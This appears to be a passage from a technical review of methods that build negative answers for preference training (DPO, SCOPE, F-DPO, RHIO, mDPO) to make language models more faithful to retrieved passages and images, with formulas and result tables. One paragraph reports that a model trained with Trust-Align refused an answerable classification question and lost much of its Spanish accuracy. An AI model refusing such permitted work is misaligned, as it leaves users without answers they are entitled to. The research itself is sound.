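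The method has some effect that doesn't depend on the grader. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-14B's multiple-choice accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5%. The grader's scores also agreed well with human ratings on a sample. But the fivefold reduction on the original questions is weaker evidence than it looks. Evaluating with a different checker and having people rate some of the answers would be more convincing.

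### Relabeling pairs

Chaduvula and colleagues correct pairs instead of dropping them. Their method, F-DPO, labels each answer as factual or hallucinated. If the positive is hallucinated and the negative is factual, it swaps them. If both have the same label, it leaves the pair unchanged. Swapping alone, with ordinary DPO, lowered the share of hallucinated answers in all five models tested, for example from 8.0% to 3.6% for Qwen2.5-14B.

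GPT-4o-mini judges truth here without being given any passages. To use the method for faithfulness, one would replace its labels with a support checker's. The next table assumes that the checker is always right.

| Positive | Negative | Gap filter | Relabeling | Relabeling without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Unsupported | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Unsupported | Supported | Dropped | Switched | Switched |
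| Supported | Supported | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |
| Unsupported | Unsupported | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |

Relabeling turns the second kind of pair, the most harmful one for SSFO, into a correct example. F-DPO can reasonably keep ties because its pairs come from a general preference collection, where the original order shows which answer is better in other respects. When the negative is an answer from memory, the order reflects no such preference. A tie between two supported answers then means that the negative is accidentally supported, and relabeling leaves that pair in place.

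When the retrieved text contains the answer to a legal question, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares candidate answers by whether they attempt the question, then by faithfulness, correctness and completeness. The first criterion on which two answers differ determines which is preferable, and the paper discards ties. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a usable pair.

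F-DPO also adds a margin $\lambda$ to pairs with different labels, so that their loss becomes

$$
-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta - \lambda)\big),
$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, before multiplication by $\beta$. In ordinary DPO, a pair loses influence as the model learns it. With $\lambda = 100$, the value used in the main results, and $\beta = 0.1$ as in the earlier example, a pair keeps nearly its full influence until $\Delta$ approaches 100. This improved the results for most models, but it requires reliable labels, since a wrongly labeled pair keeps its influence as well.

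### Agreement between judges

Another way to reduce errors is to require two judges to agree. Bergeron and colleagues did this for the pairs used to train HalluGuard, a support checker. Each pair contains two assessments of a claim. A large Qwen model wrote the assessment to prefer, and a very small one wrote the assessment to avoid. An earlier check left 83,020 pairs. Two other large models, from the Llama and Mistral families, then judged which assessment was better, and the researchers kept the 75,360 pairs for which both chose the large Qwen model's. This filtering raised the checker's balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.7%. The benefit might be larger or smaller when training a model to answer questions.

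In theory, keeping only the negatives that two checkers both accept can remove nearly all the mislabeled ones. Suppose each checker keeps 90% of unsupported answers and 15% of supported ones, and their errors are independent. Then 81% of the unsupported answers and 2.25% of the supported ones pass both checks. Of the 1,000 answers in the earlier calculation, 567 good negatives and about 7 mislabeled ones would remain, so 1.2% of the filtered set would be mislabeled.

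Real checkers have similar training and have trouble with the same paraphrases, so they often make the same mistakes. GauntletScore counts evidence against a claim only when two of its models agree. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it still rejected 17.5% of the supported ones, compared with 20.3% for its strictest model alone. It also splits claims into parts, which makes it stricter and may hide some of the benefit of agreement. Even so, the improvement is far smaller than it would be if the models' errors were independent. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as a support checker and GenDiE's loss ratio, might work better than combining two similar checkers.

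### Dropping questions that models can answer without evidence

A filter can also remove whole questions. *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) does this for a benchmark that tests reasoning over long case files. Three models from OpenAI and Google try each question without the file, and the main evaluation excludes any question that at least two of them answer correctly. The rule removed 190 of 1,604 questions, or 11.8%. The share is low partly because the case files are invented, so models can guess the answers but can't remember them.

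For training pairs, the rule needs a reference answer to each question but no support checker. It should use the model that writes the negatives, since what other models remember matters less. The rule would remove many questions on familiar subjects. For GPT-3.5, it would remove about two thirds of Natural Questions, including many on which the model remembers enough to add unsupported details. The remaining pairs would give the model little practice in leaving such details out.

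Dropping only the answers that match the reference, and retrying their questions, would save more data. But matching can misjudge an answer. "It went on sale on June 29, 2007, and was a revolutionary device" matches the reference, although its unsupported second half makes it a good negative. The passage can also support an answer that differs from the reference. Matching therefore works best for answers of a few words, while longer answers need a checker that can judge them sentence by sentence.

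## Negatives made with part of the evidence withheld

The filters described so far choose among answers that a model wrote without any passages. Another option is to limit how much of the evidence the model uses while it writes. The negative then keeps some supported content and departs from the passages elsewhere, as natural errors often do. This method requires choosing how far the negative should depart from the passages.

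### Too far and too near

A negative that ignores the passages entirely may be too easy to reject, so its pair soon contributes little to training. If training lowers the log-probability of a 20-token negative by 2.5 per token and leaves the positive's unchanged, the gap between the two log-probabilities grows by 50. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin $m$ in the DPO loss is then 5, and the pair's weight in the gradient has dropped from $0.5\beta$ to about $0.007\beta$.

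A negative that is nearly the same as the positive causes a different problem. Suppose the positive is "Apple released the first iPhone on June 29, 2007" and the negative is "The first iPhone went on sale on June 29, 2007". The passage supports both, so training can only widen the gap between their probabilities by making one wording less likely. Because the sentences are so alike, this tends to make the other less likely as well. A few such pairs do little harm, but if most pairs are like this, training keeps making the model's own fluent, faithful text less likely.

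### How SCOPE writes a negative

Duong and colleagues' method, SCOPE, sets the distance with a single number, $\alpha$. It is meant for models that do one task, such as summarizing articles or describing tables, and needs a reference text for every input.

1. Duong and colleagues split the training data in half.
2. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the references in one half.
3. For each input in the other half, the fine-tuned model and the original pretrained model write a negative together.
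4. They train the fine-tuned model with DPO on these pairs, using the references as positives.

Fine-tuning on half the data instead of all of it lowers faithfulness only slightly. On XSum, a dataset of BBC articles, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model reached an AlignScore of 56.2 after training on half the references and 56.4 after training on all of them.

In the third step, chance decides which model writes each token:

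$$
y_t^- \sim
\begin{cases}
p_{\text{ft}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}^-) & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha,\\
p_{0}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}^-) & \text{with probability } \alpha.
\end{cases}
$$

The fine-tuned model $p_{\text{ft}}$ receives the input $x$ and the text so far. The original model $p_0$ receives only the text so far, without a title or question. With $\alpha = 0$ the fine-tuned model writes everything, and with $\alpha = 1$ the original model does.

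The table traces an invented sentence about the iPhone passage with $\alpha = 0.5$, treating each word as one token.

| Text so far | Model that writes next | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | With the passage | Apple |
| Apple | Without | released |
| Apple released | With the passage | the |
| Apple released the | With the passage | iPhone |
| … the iPhone | Without | in |
| … iPhone in | With the passage | June |
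| … in June | Without | 2007 |
| … June 2007 | Without | with |
| … 2007 with | With the passage | a |
| … with a | Without | touchscreen |

The model without the passage wrote half of the words, but most of them did no harm. Almost any writer would have used "released" and "in" there, and the model produced "2007" correctly from memory. The sentence first departs from the passage at "with", which introduces a detail that the passage doesn't contain. After that, even the model that has the passage can only continue a phrase that the passage doesn't support. The result is a good negative because it is mostly supported, with one true but unsupported addition.

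The same mechanism can ruin a negative. If the model without the input writes the opening words, it can start on any subject, and the other model will tend to continue on that subject because it also conditions on the text so far.

### Three ranges of $\alpha$

One of Duong and colleagues' inputs is a table listing Daniel Henry Chamberlain as the 76th governor of South Carolina, who took office on December 1, 1874. They give a sample negative for each of ten values of $\alpha$, including these.

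| $\alpha$ | What the negative says |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | Chamberlain was the 76th governor of South Carolina in 1874. |
| 0.1 | He was the 76th governor, and the first elected by popular vote. |
| 0.4 | He was the first woman elected as a governor in the United States. |
| 0.5 | He was the 7th governor, from December 1974, and a Democrat. |
| 0.8 | A Japanese amateur astronomer made a discovery in 1995. |
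| 0.9 | A string of terms from biological classification |

Training goes wrong when $\alpha$ is low. Duong and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of both positives and negatives fell, the model began to repeat itself, and its word overlap with the references dropped sharply. They explain that the negatives are too close to what the model itself would write, so training can't make them less likely while keeping the positives likely.

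Many negatives at $\alpha = 0.1$ contain no unsupported addition, although the sample for that setting looks like an ideal negative, with a single natural addition that the table doesn't support. In a ten-word sentence, the chance that the model without the input writes none of the words is $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$. Such a sentence is generated in the same way as the sample for 0.0, which is fully supported, and using a supported sentence as a negative penalizes a correct answer. So wrong labels may be causing some of the harm that Duong and colleagues attribute to closeness. Running a support checker over the negatives at $\alpha = 0.1$ and training only on the unsupported ones would help separate the two explanations.

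In the middle range, the probability of the negatives falls gradually while that of the positives stays steady, and faithfulness improves. At high values, the model separates the two almost at once and learns very little, and its scores return to those of ordinary fine-tuning.

The useful range was about 0.4 to 0.6 for both tables and summaries. Duong and colleagues chose the value in this range with the best automatic faithfulness score on held-out data, which was 0.5 in most cases and 0.4 for medical articles. At these settings, the model that does not see the input writes around half of the tokens, although they describe the procedure as drawing mainly from the model that does. Far fewer than half of the words may be wrong, however, as the iPhone sentence shows.

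The best value of $\alpha$ probably depends on the text's length and predictability, so 0.5 may not be best for other tasks. A support checker can't replace this tuning by itself, because a low score can show that a negative lacks support but not that it is close enough to be useful. On XSum, the negatives' AlignScore fell at first as $\alpha$ rose, then gradually increased and settled above zero. Duong and colleagues suspect that AlignScore is unreliable on completely irrelevant text.

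### Results on summaries and tables

The next table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The faithfulness score comes from AlignScore for summaries. For tables and other structured data, it comes from a checker that penalizes both unsupported statements and missing facts. The last column gives word overlap with the reference, measured by ROUGE-L for summaries and BLEU for the rest.

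| Data | Faithfulness: fine-tuning → SCOPE | Overlap: fine-tuning → SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| XSum (news) | 56.25 → 65.10 | 34.92 → 27.58 |
| PubMed (medical articles) | 46.89 → 58.17 | 24.58 → 24.00 |
| SAMSum (chat messages) | 80.66 → 83.67 | 45.20 → 42.15 |
| ToTTo (Wikipedia tables) | 46.42 → 51.88 | not available |
| FeTaQA (questions about tables) | 39.06 → 42.97 | 39.72 → 38.96 |
| WebNLG (facts from a database) | 79.36 → 83.42 | 48.37 → 48.16 |
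| E2E (restaurant data) | 92.62 → 94.64 | 41.81 → 38.70 |

Faithfulness rises in every case. Context-aware decoding reached only 57.58 on XSum and 52.68 on PubMed. The strongest evidence that the negatives matter comes from varying $\alpha$, which changes the negatives but not the training procedure. Depending on $\alpha$, training does damage, brings improvement or has no effect.

The large fall in overlap on XSum is harder to judge. Duong and colleagues suggest that the model has moved away from habits of ordinary fine-tuning, such as adding irrelevant material. Another of their experiments supports this. A Llama 2 model of the same size, fine-tuned on general instructions instead of XSum, had an AlignScore of 84.70 on XSum but a ROUGE-L of only 19.46. Fine-tuning on XSum's references apparently makes a model's summaries more like those references but less faithful to the article. SCOPE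 partly reverses this effect, but its AlignScore of 65.10 is still far below 84.70. Some of the remaining difference may come from the style and length of the summaries.

A higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. On XSum, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increased ROUGE-L from 30.66 to 33.80 but lowered AlignScore from 65.37 to 59.30.

A summary can get a high AlignScore and still include details that are not in the article. In one article, a footballer identified only as Fischer moves from Ajax to Middlesbrough. The fine-tuned model's summary names a different player, Nicklas Bendtner, and scores 0.4 out of 100. The SCOPE summary scores 82.65, although it calls him "Nicky Fischer" and mentions an undisclosed fee, and the article contains neither the first name nor the fee.

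In another summary, a manager "hurts" to be "ashamed" of his team's "horrendous" run. The sentence strings together words quoted from the article and barely makes sense, but the summary scores 86.5. Duong and colleagues acknowledge that SCOPE's summaries tend to quote the article directly. These examples come from cases in which GPT-4 preferred the SCOPE summary, so they weren't chosen to make the method look bad.

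SCOPE also did better in a blind human evaluation, in which five annotators each compared 25 pairs of descriptions of ToTTo tables, one from SCOPE and one from the fine-tuned model. They judged SCOPE's description more faithful in 50 of the 125 pairs (40.0%) and the fine-tuned model's in 19 (15.2%). Two equally faithful models would very rarely produce such an uneven split by chance. The other 56 pairs (44.8%) were ties. Annotators had to call a tie whenever both descriptions contained an error, so the comparison doesn't show how many of SCOPE's descriptions were free of errors.

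### SCOPE on question answering

Wang and colleagues got a less favorable result for SCOPE when they compared it with their own method, REFO. They trained on MS MARCO's search questions and tested on question answering and instruction following. The FollowBench score in the last row is the average number of consecutive difficulty levels at which a model satisfies its instructions.

| Test | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
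|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 73.5% → 76.7% | 79.4% → 79.8% | 67.8% → 49.6% |
| ConFiQA, several conflicts | 33.7% → 63.8% | 40.2% → 31.0% | 27.8% → 26.7% |
| SQuAD | 88.2% → 68.8% | 90.3% → 78.5% | 84.8% → 54.0% |
| MemoTrap | 73.6% → 10.0% | 54.2% → 44.6% | 34.3% → 6.0% |
| FollowBench | 2.75 → 0.16 | 2.90 → 0.42 | 2.32 → 0.02 |

Llama's accuracy on passages that contradict several known facts nearly doubled, so that model was certainly still using its input. But its ability to follow instructions almost disappeared. The MemoTrap result may have the same cause, since finishing a proverb with an unfamiliar word requires following an odd instruction.

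The changed setting probably explains much of this. SCOPE begins by fine-tuning on the references for one task, and Duong and colleagues tested each model on the task it had trained for, whereas Wang and colleagues trained on one kind of data and tested on many. A chat model can lose general skills when it is fine-tuned on a narrow set of answers, regardless of which negatives are used afterwards. ChatQA and Trust-Align, two other training methods in the same comparison, also lowered Llama's FollowBench score, to 1.09 and 0.06 respectively.

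Duong and colleagues' experiment with general instructions supports the same conclusion. SCOPE barely changed the average over five tests of knowledge and reasoning (49.6% compared with 49.4%), though none of these tests measures how well a model follows detailed instructions. SCOPE also helped less in this experiment, raising AlignScore on XSum from 84.70 to 86.59.

The narrow data explains the SQuAD results less well. All three models lost 12 to 31 points, even though answering a question from a passage is close to what MS MARCO trains. An unsuitable $\alpha$ could have caused the losses, since low values make text degenerate, but the paper's implementation details don't give the value used. The paper also doesn't report how the models performed after the initial fine-tuning, before they trained on any negatives. That measurement would show whether the references or the negatives caused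 the losses. Until someone makes it, SCOPE is a reasonable choice for a single-task model but a risky one for a general assistant.

### Switching off the heads that copy

RHIO, a method by Huang and colleagues, leaves the passages in the input but impairs the model's ability to copy from them by acting on its attention heads. As a model writes a token, each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and passes on information mainly from those with the highest weights. Retrieval heads are the ones that give the most weight to a token in the input while the model copies it.

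To find the attention heads that retrieve information from the context, researchers hide a sentence, the "needle", in irrelevant text and ask a question that it answers. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) score each head by the share of the needle's tokens that received the head's highest attention weight as the model wrote them. A head that did this for 6 of a needle's 10 tokens scores 0.6 on that test, and its final score is the average over all tests.

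RHIO sets the attention weights of the 100 highest-scoring heads to zero and has the model answer as usual. The answers stay largely fluent. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this lowered the average faithfulness score of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 80.1 to 41.1, and that of a 70-billion-parameter model from 86.4 to 51.5. The larger model's score fell less, probably because 100 heads are a smaller share of its total. The number of heads, like $\alpha$ in SCOPE, can be too low or too high and likely needs adjusting for each model.

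A score of 41 also means that the evidence still supports much of the content in the negatives. RHIO doesn't filter its negatives, but like CoFE, it trains with separate markers for faithful and unfaithful answers, so wrong labels do less harm than in DPO.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, adding these negatives raised the average faithfulness score from 74.4 to 80.4. Huang and colleagues then had the model predict each token twice, once after each marker, and favor tokens that were more likely after the faithful marker. This raised the score to 83.8, slightly above GPT-4o's 82.3. Human annotators found 87.5% of its statements fully supported, compared with 76.8% for the model fine-tuned on faithful answers alone. They also rated its answers more complete (3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2), so the model hadn't become more faithful merely by leaving things out.

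### Whose errors to learn from

Huang and colleagues found that two Llama 2 models each learned more from their own induced errors than from the other's. This fits the argument about distance, since lowering the probability of a mistake is only useful if the model was likely to make it. But the evidence covers only two models from one family.

Ma and Okazaki ran a broader test with DPO. Their method, RetMask, uses a model's normal answer as the positive and its answer with the retrieval heads switched off as the negative. The same model writes both, whereas RHIO's positives come from a much larger and newer model than its negatives. They compared several sources of negatives on HELMET, a collection of tasks with long inputs. These are the average scores with inputs of 128,000 tokens.

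| Source of negatives | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.40 | 44.73 |
| The same model's lower-quality answers | 46.05 | 44.49 |
| The model with random heads switched off | 47.04 | 45.86 |
| The model with only other heads switched off | 47.19 | 45.48 |
| A smaller model | 47.53 | 45.51 |
| The model with retrieval heads switched off | 48.68 | 45.62 |

With Llama, retrieval heads are clearly the best ones to switch off. Switching off other heads also makes the model worse, but training with the resulting negatives helps less, so the kind of error matters as well as the amount. With Qwen, the differences at this length are small, and switching off random heads works slightly better, though it works much worse at most shorter lengths. Ma and Okazaki think this is because Qwen spreads copying over more heads, so no small set controls it. They find larger gains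 in models where few heads do most of the copying, but they tested only four models.

HELMET doesn't measure faithfulness directly, and the training data were ordinary chat requests averaging 64 tokens, with little evidence to copy from. Llama gained most on writing answers with citations, from 3.09 to 5.25, and on ranking passages, from 13.73 to 18.16. Its score on questions with retrieved passages rose only from 58.58 to 59.71, while training on negatives from the smaller model raised it to 60.83. The advantage of a model's own induced errors therefore remains uncertain on this task, which matters most here.

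### Refilling words without the image

For a model that describes pictures, the image is the evidence, and part of an answer can be written without it. Sun, Min and colleagues (2025) do this in *Mitigating Low-Level Visual Hallucinations Requires Self-Awareness* for questions about image quality, such as blur, noise and lighting. They mask some words in a correct answer and have a model fill the gaps without seeing the image. "The photo is dark and its left side is blurred" might become "The photo is bright and its left side is sharp".

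This method keeps the surrounding words fixed, so the negative stays close to the positive and an error can't spread. SCOPE leaves to chance where the negative departs from the evidence, and one bad word can take the rest of the sentence off the subject. A familiar weakness remains, which is that the model may guess the right word. Many photos are dark, and parts of pictures are often described as "blurred". Sun and colleagues describe no check that the refilled answer is wrong.

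They also make a third answer by replacing the masked parts with "I don't know", and they rank it between the other two. With $r_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$ for the correct answer (1), the "I don't know" answer (2) and the refilled answer (3), training maximizes the probability of the desired ranking,

$$
\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}} \cdot \frac{e^{r_2}}{e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}} .
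$$

The left factor rewards the model for preferring the correct answer to both alternatives, and the right factor rewards it for preferring an admission of ignorance to a guess. At the start of training every $r_i$ is 0, so the product is $\frac13 \cdot \frac12 = \frac16$.

On 2,990 multiple-choice questions, the full method raised the share of correct answers from 72.8% to 81.3%. It also raised the share of questions that the model declined to answer and would otherwise have got wrong, from 0.6% to 6.8%. But the full method includes ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers. When Sun and colleagues trained only on the ranked answers, accuracy rose by 2.6 points on yes-or-no questions, 1.2 on "how" questions and 0.1 on "what" questions. They didn't compare the refilled answers with any other kind of negative, so how much the refilled answers contributed is unknown.

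*LPOI* (2025) hides part of the image instead of part of the answer. It uses an object detector to find something that the correct answer mentions, covers it, and marks the spot, for example with a red circle. The original answer then describes something the image no longer shows. If a vision model doesn't hallucinate when given the covered image, the method covers a different object. A similar approach for text would delete the sentence with the release date from the iPhone passage. "June 29, 2007" would then be an unsupported answer, provided a checker confirmed that no other sentence gave the date.

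Switching off attention heads could also produce negatives for images. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) identifies heads that point to the part of an image a question refers to. In eleven models, switching off 20 of them, about 2% of the total, lowered accuracy at locating objects by up to 80 percentage points, while switching off 20 random heads had little effect. The impaired models still gave coordinates in the right format, but for the wrong place, and answered questions fluently without regard to the picture. Five to ten examples were enough to find nearly the same heads as 200, so the search would add little work to making the negatives.

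## Negatives that differ from the positive in more than support

Taking the passages away can change how an answer begins, how long it is and how likely it is to be true, as well as whether it has support. If one of these other differences appears in most pairs, the model can learn that difference and still use its passages much as it did before.

### How an opening phrase lowers the loss

Suppose a model gives the same answer to the iPhone question with and without the passage, apart from the first words.

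- Positive: Based on the passages, the first iPhone went on sale on June 29, 2007.
- Negative: The first iPhone went on sale on June 29, 2007.

The log-probability of an answer is that of its opening plus that of the rest, given the opening. The number inside the DPO loss therefore has two parts,

$$
m = \beta\,(\Delta_{\text{opening}} + \Delta_{\text{rest}}),
$$

where each $\Delta$ is the amount by which training has widened the gap between the two log-probabilities in that part of the answer. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. It depends only on the sum, so a change in the opening counts as much as a change in the content.

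Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model begins its answer with "Based" 30% of the time and with "The" 50% of the time. If training raises "Based" to nearly 100%, its log-probability rises by 1.2. If "The" drops to about three in a billion, its log-probability falls by 18.8. The gap shifts by 20, so $m = 2$, and the loss falls from 0.693 to $-\log\sigma(2) \approx 0.127$, even though the model treats the date exactly as before. A less extreme drop in "The", to one in a thousand, would still lower the loss to 0.39.

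In most real pairs the content differs too, and the shortcut also slows learning from that difference. As $m$ rises from 0 to 2, a pair's weight in the gradient falls from $0.5\beta$ to $0.12\beta$, so the opening phrase alone would remove about three quarters of the pair's influence.

A shortcut of this kind is also easy to learn because hundreds of pairs can share the same opening, and they all shift the probabilities of the same few tokens in the same direction. The unsupported words, by contrast, differ for every question.

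### Other differences that come from withholding the passages

A model seldom refers to passages it doesn't have, so citations and phrases like "Based on the passages" occur mainly in positives. Training can then teach the model to mention its sources without relying on them. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model answered before SSFO training, "According to the text, Molly Ringwald plays the role of Grace Bowman." The text had been altered for the test and gave the role to an actress called Ferraro.

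Length is a particularly strong cue. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, measured 15,443 pairs of faithful and unfaithful answers from PHANTOM, a benchmark built on company filings with the US securities regulator. The unfaithful answers average 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. About three quarters of the unfaithful answers have at least 55 words, and about three quarters of the faithful ones have at most 55, so a cutoff at 55 words would classify roughly 75% of the answers correctly without using the question or the filing.

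DPO sums log-probabilities over all tokens, so unequal lengths cause another problem. If each word counts as one token and training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.5 in both answers, the gap between two answers of average length in PHANTOM grows by $0.5 \times 41.5 \approx 20.8$. The loss then falls to about 0.12, even though the model has only become worse at predicting both answers.

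Length also predicts hallucinations that models weren't prompted to produce. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found that one model hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its responses and 85% of the longest fifth. The same error rate per claim could produce both figures. If every claim has an independent 10% chance of lacking support, a response with 3 claims contains at least one unsupported claim 27% of the time, and a response with 18 claims does so 85% of the time. Length therefore helps predict the label when a single label covers the whole answer. Labeling individual sentences would largely avoid this.

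Response length alone can predict hallucination surprisingly well. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, a predictor using only length ranked a hallucinated response above a clean one 84% of the time. Adding the model's confidence and the question type raised this only to 86%. On narrow questions with short answers of similar length, however, length did no better than chance. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answer length could match or beat elaborate methods of detecting hallucinations, though it tested whether answers were correct, not whether a passage supported them.

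If the negatives are longer than the positives, the model may learn to be brief and leave out supported details. The positives can also be longer, when the passages supply a lot of material. The model may then learn to write more, which gives it more opportunities to add something unsupported.

Refusals can also be unevenly split between positives and negatives. SSFO discards pairs whose negative is "I don't know" but has no matching rule for positives, so any refusals left in the data are preferred answers. This might teach the model to refuse more often, whatever the passage contains. Tang and colleagues give an example of such a refusal from a model trained with Trust-Align, another DPO method. When asked to classify a short text about a New York assemblyman and name its main topic, the model apologized for not finding an answer in the search results. Its accuracy on Spanish questions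 with passages had also fallen from 78.6% to 20.2%, and frequent refusals are one possible reason.

The positive and negative answers may interpret an ambiguous question differently. "When was the first Apple iPhone made?" could be about the announcement, the release or the start of production. The model may choose one reading when it has the passage and another when it answers from memory. If the positives usually give release dates and the negatives announcement dates, the model may learn to give release dates. GenDiE's questions are ambiguous by design, but from the second sentence on, the positive and negative continue the same partial answer, which usually settles the reading.

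Truth is harder to separate from support, and filtering can make the problem worse. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers from memory, 600 are true and supported, 100 are true but unsupported, and 300 are false and unsupported. A perfect support checker removes the 600 supported answers, which raises the share of false negatives from 30% to 75%. If the positives are all true, a model could then rank three quarters of the pairs correctly without using the passage, by preferring the answer it rates as more likely to be true. In a knowledge conflict, that preference favors memory over the evidence.

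Context-DPO creates the opposite association. Its altered passages make the positives false and the negatives true, so a model could learn to avoid familiar facts. Training on both kinds of pair would weaken both associations, especially if some negatives were true but unsupported, such as the remark about the iPhone's 3.5-inch screen.

In GenDiE's first round, crowdworkers wrote the positives and the model wrote the negatives, so the model may learn to write like a crowdworker. Li and colleagues also tested a variant that keeps the crowdworkers' sentences as positives in every round. Its faithfulness falls further behind the full method's between the second and third rounds. Learning the crowdworkers' style could explain this, but so could the lack of new positives.

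### The screen-cleaning pair

Tang and colleagues argue that SSFO avoids style differences because the same model writes both answers in a pair, so training can concentrate on faithfulness. The next table compares the two SSFO answers to their example question, which asks how to clean a computer screen safely.

| | Positive, written with the passages | Negative, written from memory |
|---|---|---|
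| Opening | "Based on the passages, to safely clean your computer screen" | "To safely clean your computer screen" |
| Layout | Two numbered instructions | Two ordinary sentences |
| Length | 29 words | 32 words |
| Cloth | Microfiber | Microfiber, or another soft, dry cloth |
| Wiping | Gently, without too much pressure | Gently |
| Things to avoid | Paper towels, kitchen towels and household rags | Liquids, chemicals and abrasive materials |

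The two answers are similar in length and vocabulary. But the positive begins by naming the passages, using the same phrase as in the calculation above. The procedure makes this likely, since only the prompt for the positive starts with "Based on the following context". The numbered list is another difference, although it may be an accident of this pair.

Much of the negative also agrees with the positive. Both recommend wiping gently with a microfiber cloth, so any passages that support this advice in one answer support it in the other. The warnings about liquids and chemicals seem most likely to be unsupported. But DPO lowers the probability of the whole negative relative to the positive, including its sound advice about the cloth.

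The argument about a single author has some force when comparing SSFO with other methods. In Trust-Align, two different models wrote the positive and negative answers to the same question, and the positive is long and full of citations while the negative is short. Using one model removes differences between authors, but not differences caused by the prompts. In PHANTOM, one Llama model wrote both the faithful and the unfaithful answers, and they still differ in length by a factor of two. PHANTOM's negatives were deliberately unfaithful, so the gap in SSFO's data may well be smaller.

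The two answers in Context-DPO's pair for this question match most closely in form. One recommends a clean, dry microfiber cloth and the other a clean, dry paper towel, but they are otherwise identical. Tang and colleagues rightly regard this as a simple swap of one item, but it leaves the model little else to learn from the pair.

An opening phrase such as "Based on the text" can't explain all of SSFO's success. On NQ-Swap, an answer gets credit only if it gives the altered name, and SSFO improved those scores for every model. The phrase might help if beginning an answer this way makes the model more likely to continue with words from the passage. The published examples don't show how much it contributes, because models also used such openings before training.

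An easy test would be to delete the opening phrase from every positive, train again and compare the scores. If they stay the same, the phrase did no harm. Asking for an answer without an introduction in both prompts would prevent the difference.

### Training on images without the images

Researchers who train models to describe images have tested more directly whether preference training uses the evidence. *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied DPO to Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, using 10,000 pairs of answers to questions about images, then repeated the training with all the images removed. On MMHalBench, a test of answers about images, the model trained without images scored about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

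The pairs had therefore taught the model something that raised its score but did not require the images. Wang and colleagues call this an "unconditional preference", meaning a preference for one answer over another regardless of the image. The experiment doesn't prove that the two models learned the same thing, and there was little improvement to lose, since ordinary DPO had raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28 on a scale from 0 to 6.

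*PEA-DPO* (2026) analyzes the problem by asking how much the image adds to the preference. For a question $q$ and an image $v$, one can write

$$
\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid q,v)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid q,v)}
= \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid q)}
+ \big[\ell(y^+) - \ell(y^-)\big],
\qquad
\ell(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid q,v)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid q)} .
$$

The first term on the right is the preference the model would have without the image, and the bracketed term is what the image adds to that preference. Training can increase the left side by increasing only the first term. The same equation holds for passages, where $\ell(y)$ is the rise in log-probability that GenDiE's filter and context-aware decoding use.

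The remedy in mDPO is to hold the answer fixed and change the image. Besides the usual DPO loss, it uses

$$
-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid q,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid q,v)}
-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid q,v')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid q,v')}\right),
$$

where $v'$ is a damaged copy of the image. The same answer appears in both terms. If the model simply becomes more likely to use its opening phrase, or to write answers of that length, both terms rise equally and the loss stays the same. To lower the loss, the answer has to become more likely with the right image than with the damaged one.

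mDPO also adds a term that discourages the model from making the positive less likely than it is under the reference model. The table gives results for Bunny. The middle column is the share of image descriptions that mention an object the image doesn't contain. The last column, measured on a separate test, is the share of the objects in an image that the model mentions.

| Training | MMHalBench score | Descriptions with absent objects | Objects mentioned |
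|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 43.0% | 75.6% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% | 74.1% |
| mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0% | 67.4% |
| mDPO without the image contrast | 2.36 | 40.3% | not available |

Most of the gain disappears without the image contrast. The gain is especially large on questions that assume something false about the image, where the score rises from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO. But the mDPO model also mentions fewer of the objects in the image, so some of its improved accuracy may come from saying less.

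The choice of $v'$ also matters. Random crops covering up to 20% of the original image gave the best results. With a random unrelated image, 40.7% of descriptions contained absent objects, slightly more than with no image contrast. Wang and colleagues think that unrelated images are too easy to recognize as wrong. They also suggest that DPO may ignore parts of an input other than images. For text, the equivalent of using a crop would be to contrast the right passage with a similar one that lacks the answer.

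### Objections and refinements

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, object to the mathematics of mDPO. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels in DPO only because both answers have the same input. In mDPO the inputs differ, and the difference of rewards should contain the extra term

$$
\beta\log Z(q,v) - \beta\log Z(q,v').
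$$

The mDPO loss leaves this out. The objection is correct, so the loss does not follow from the preference model behind DPO. It can still be a useful training signal, and the results for Bunny suggest that it is.

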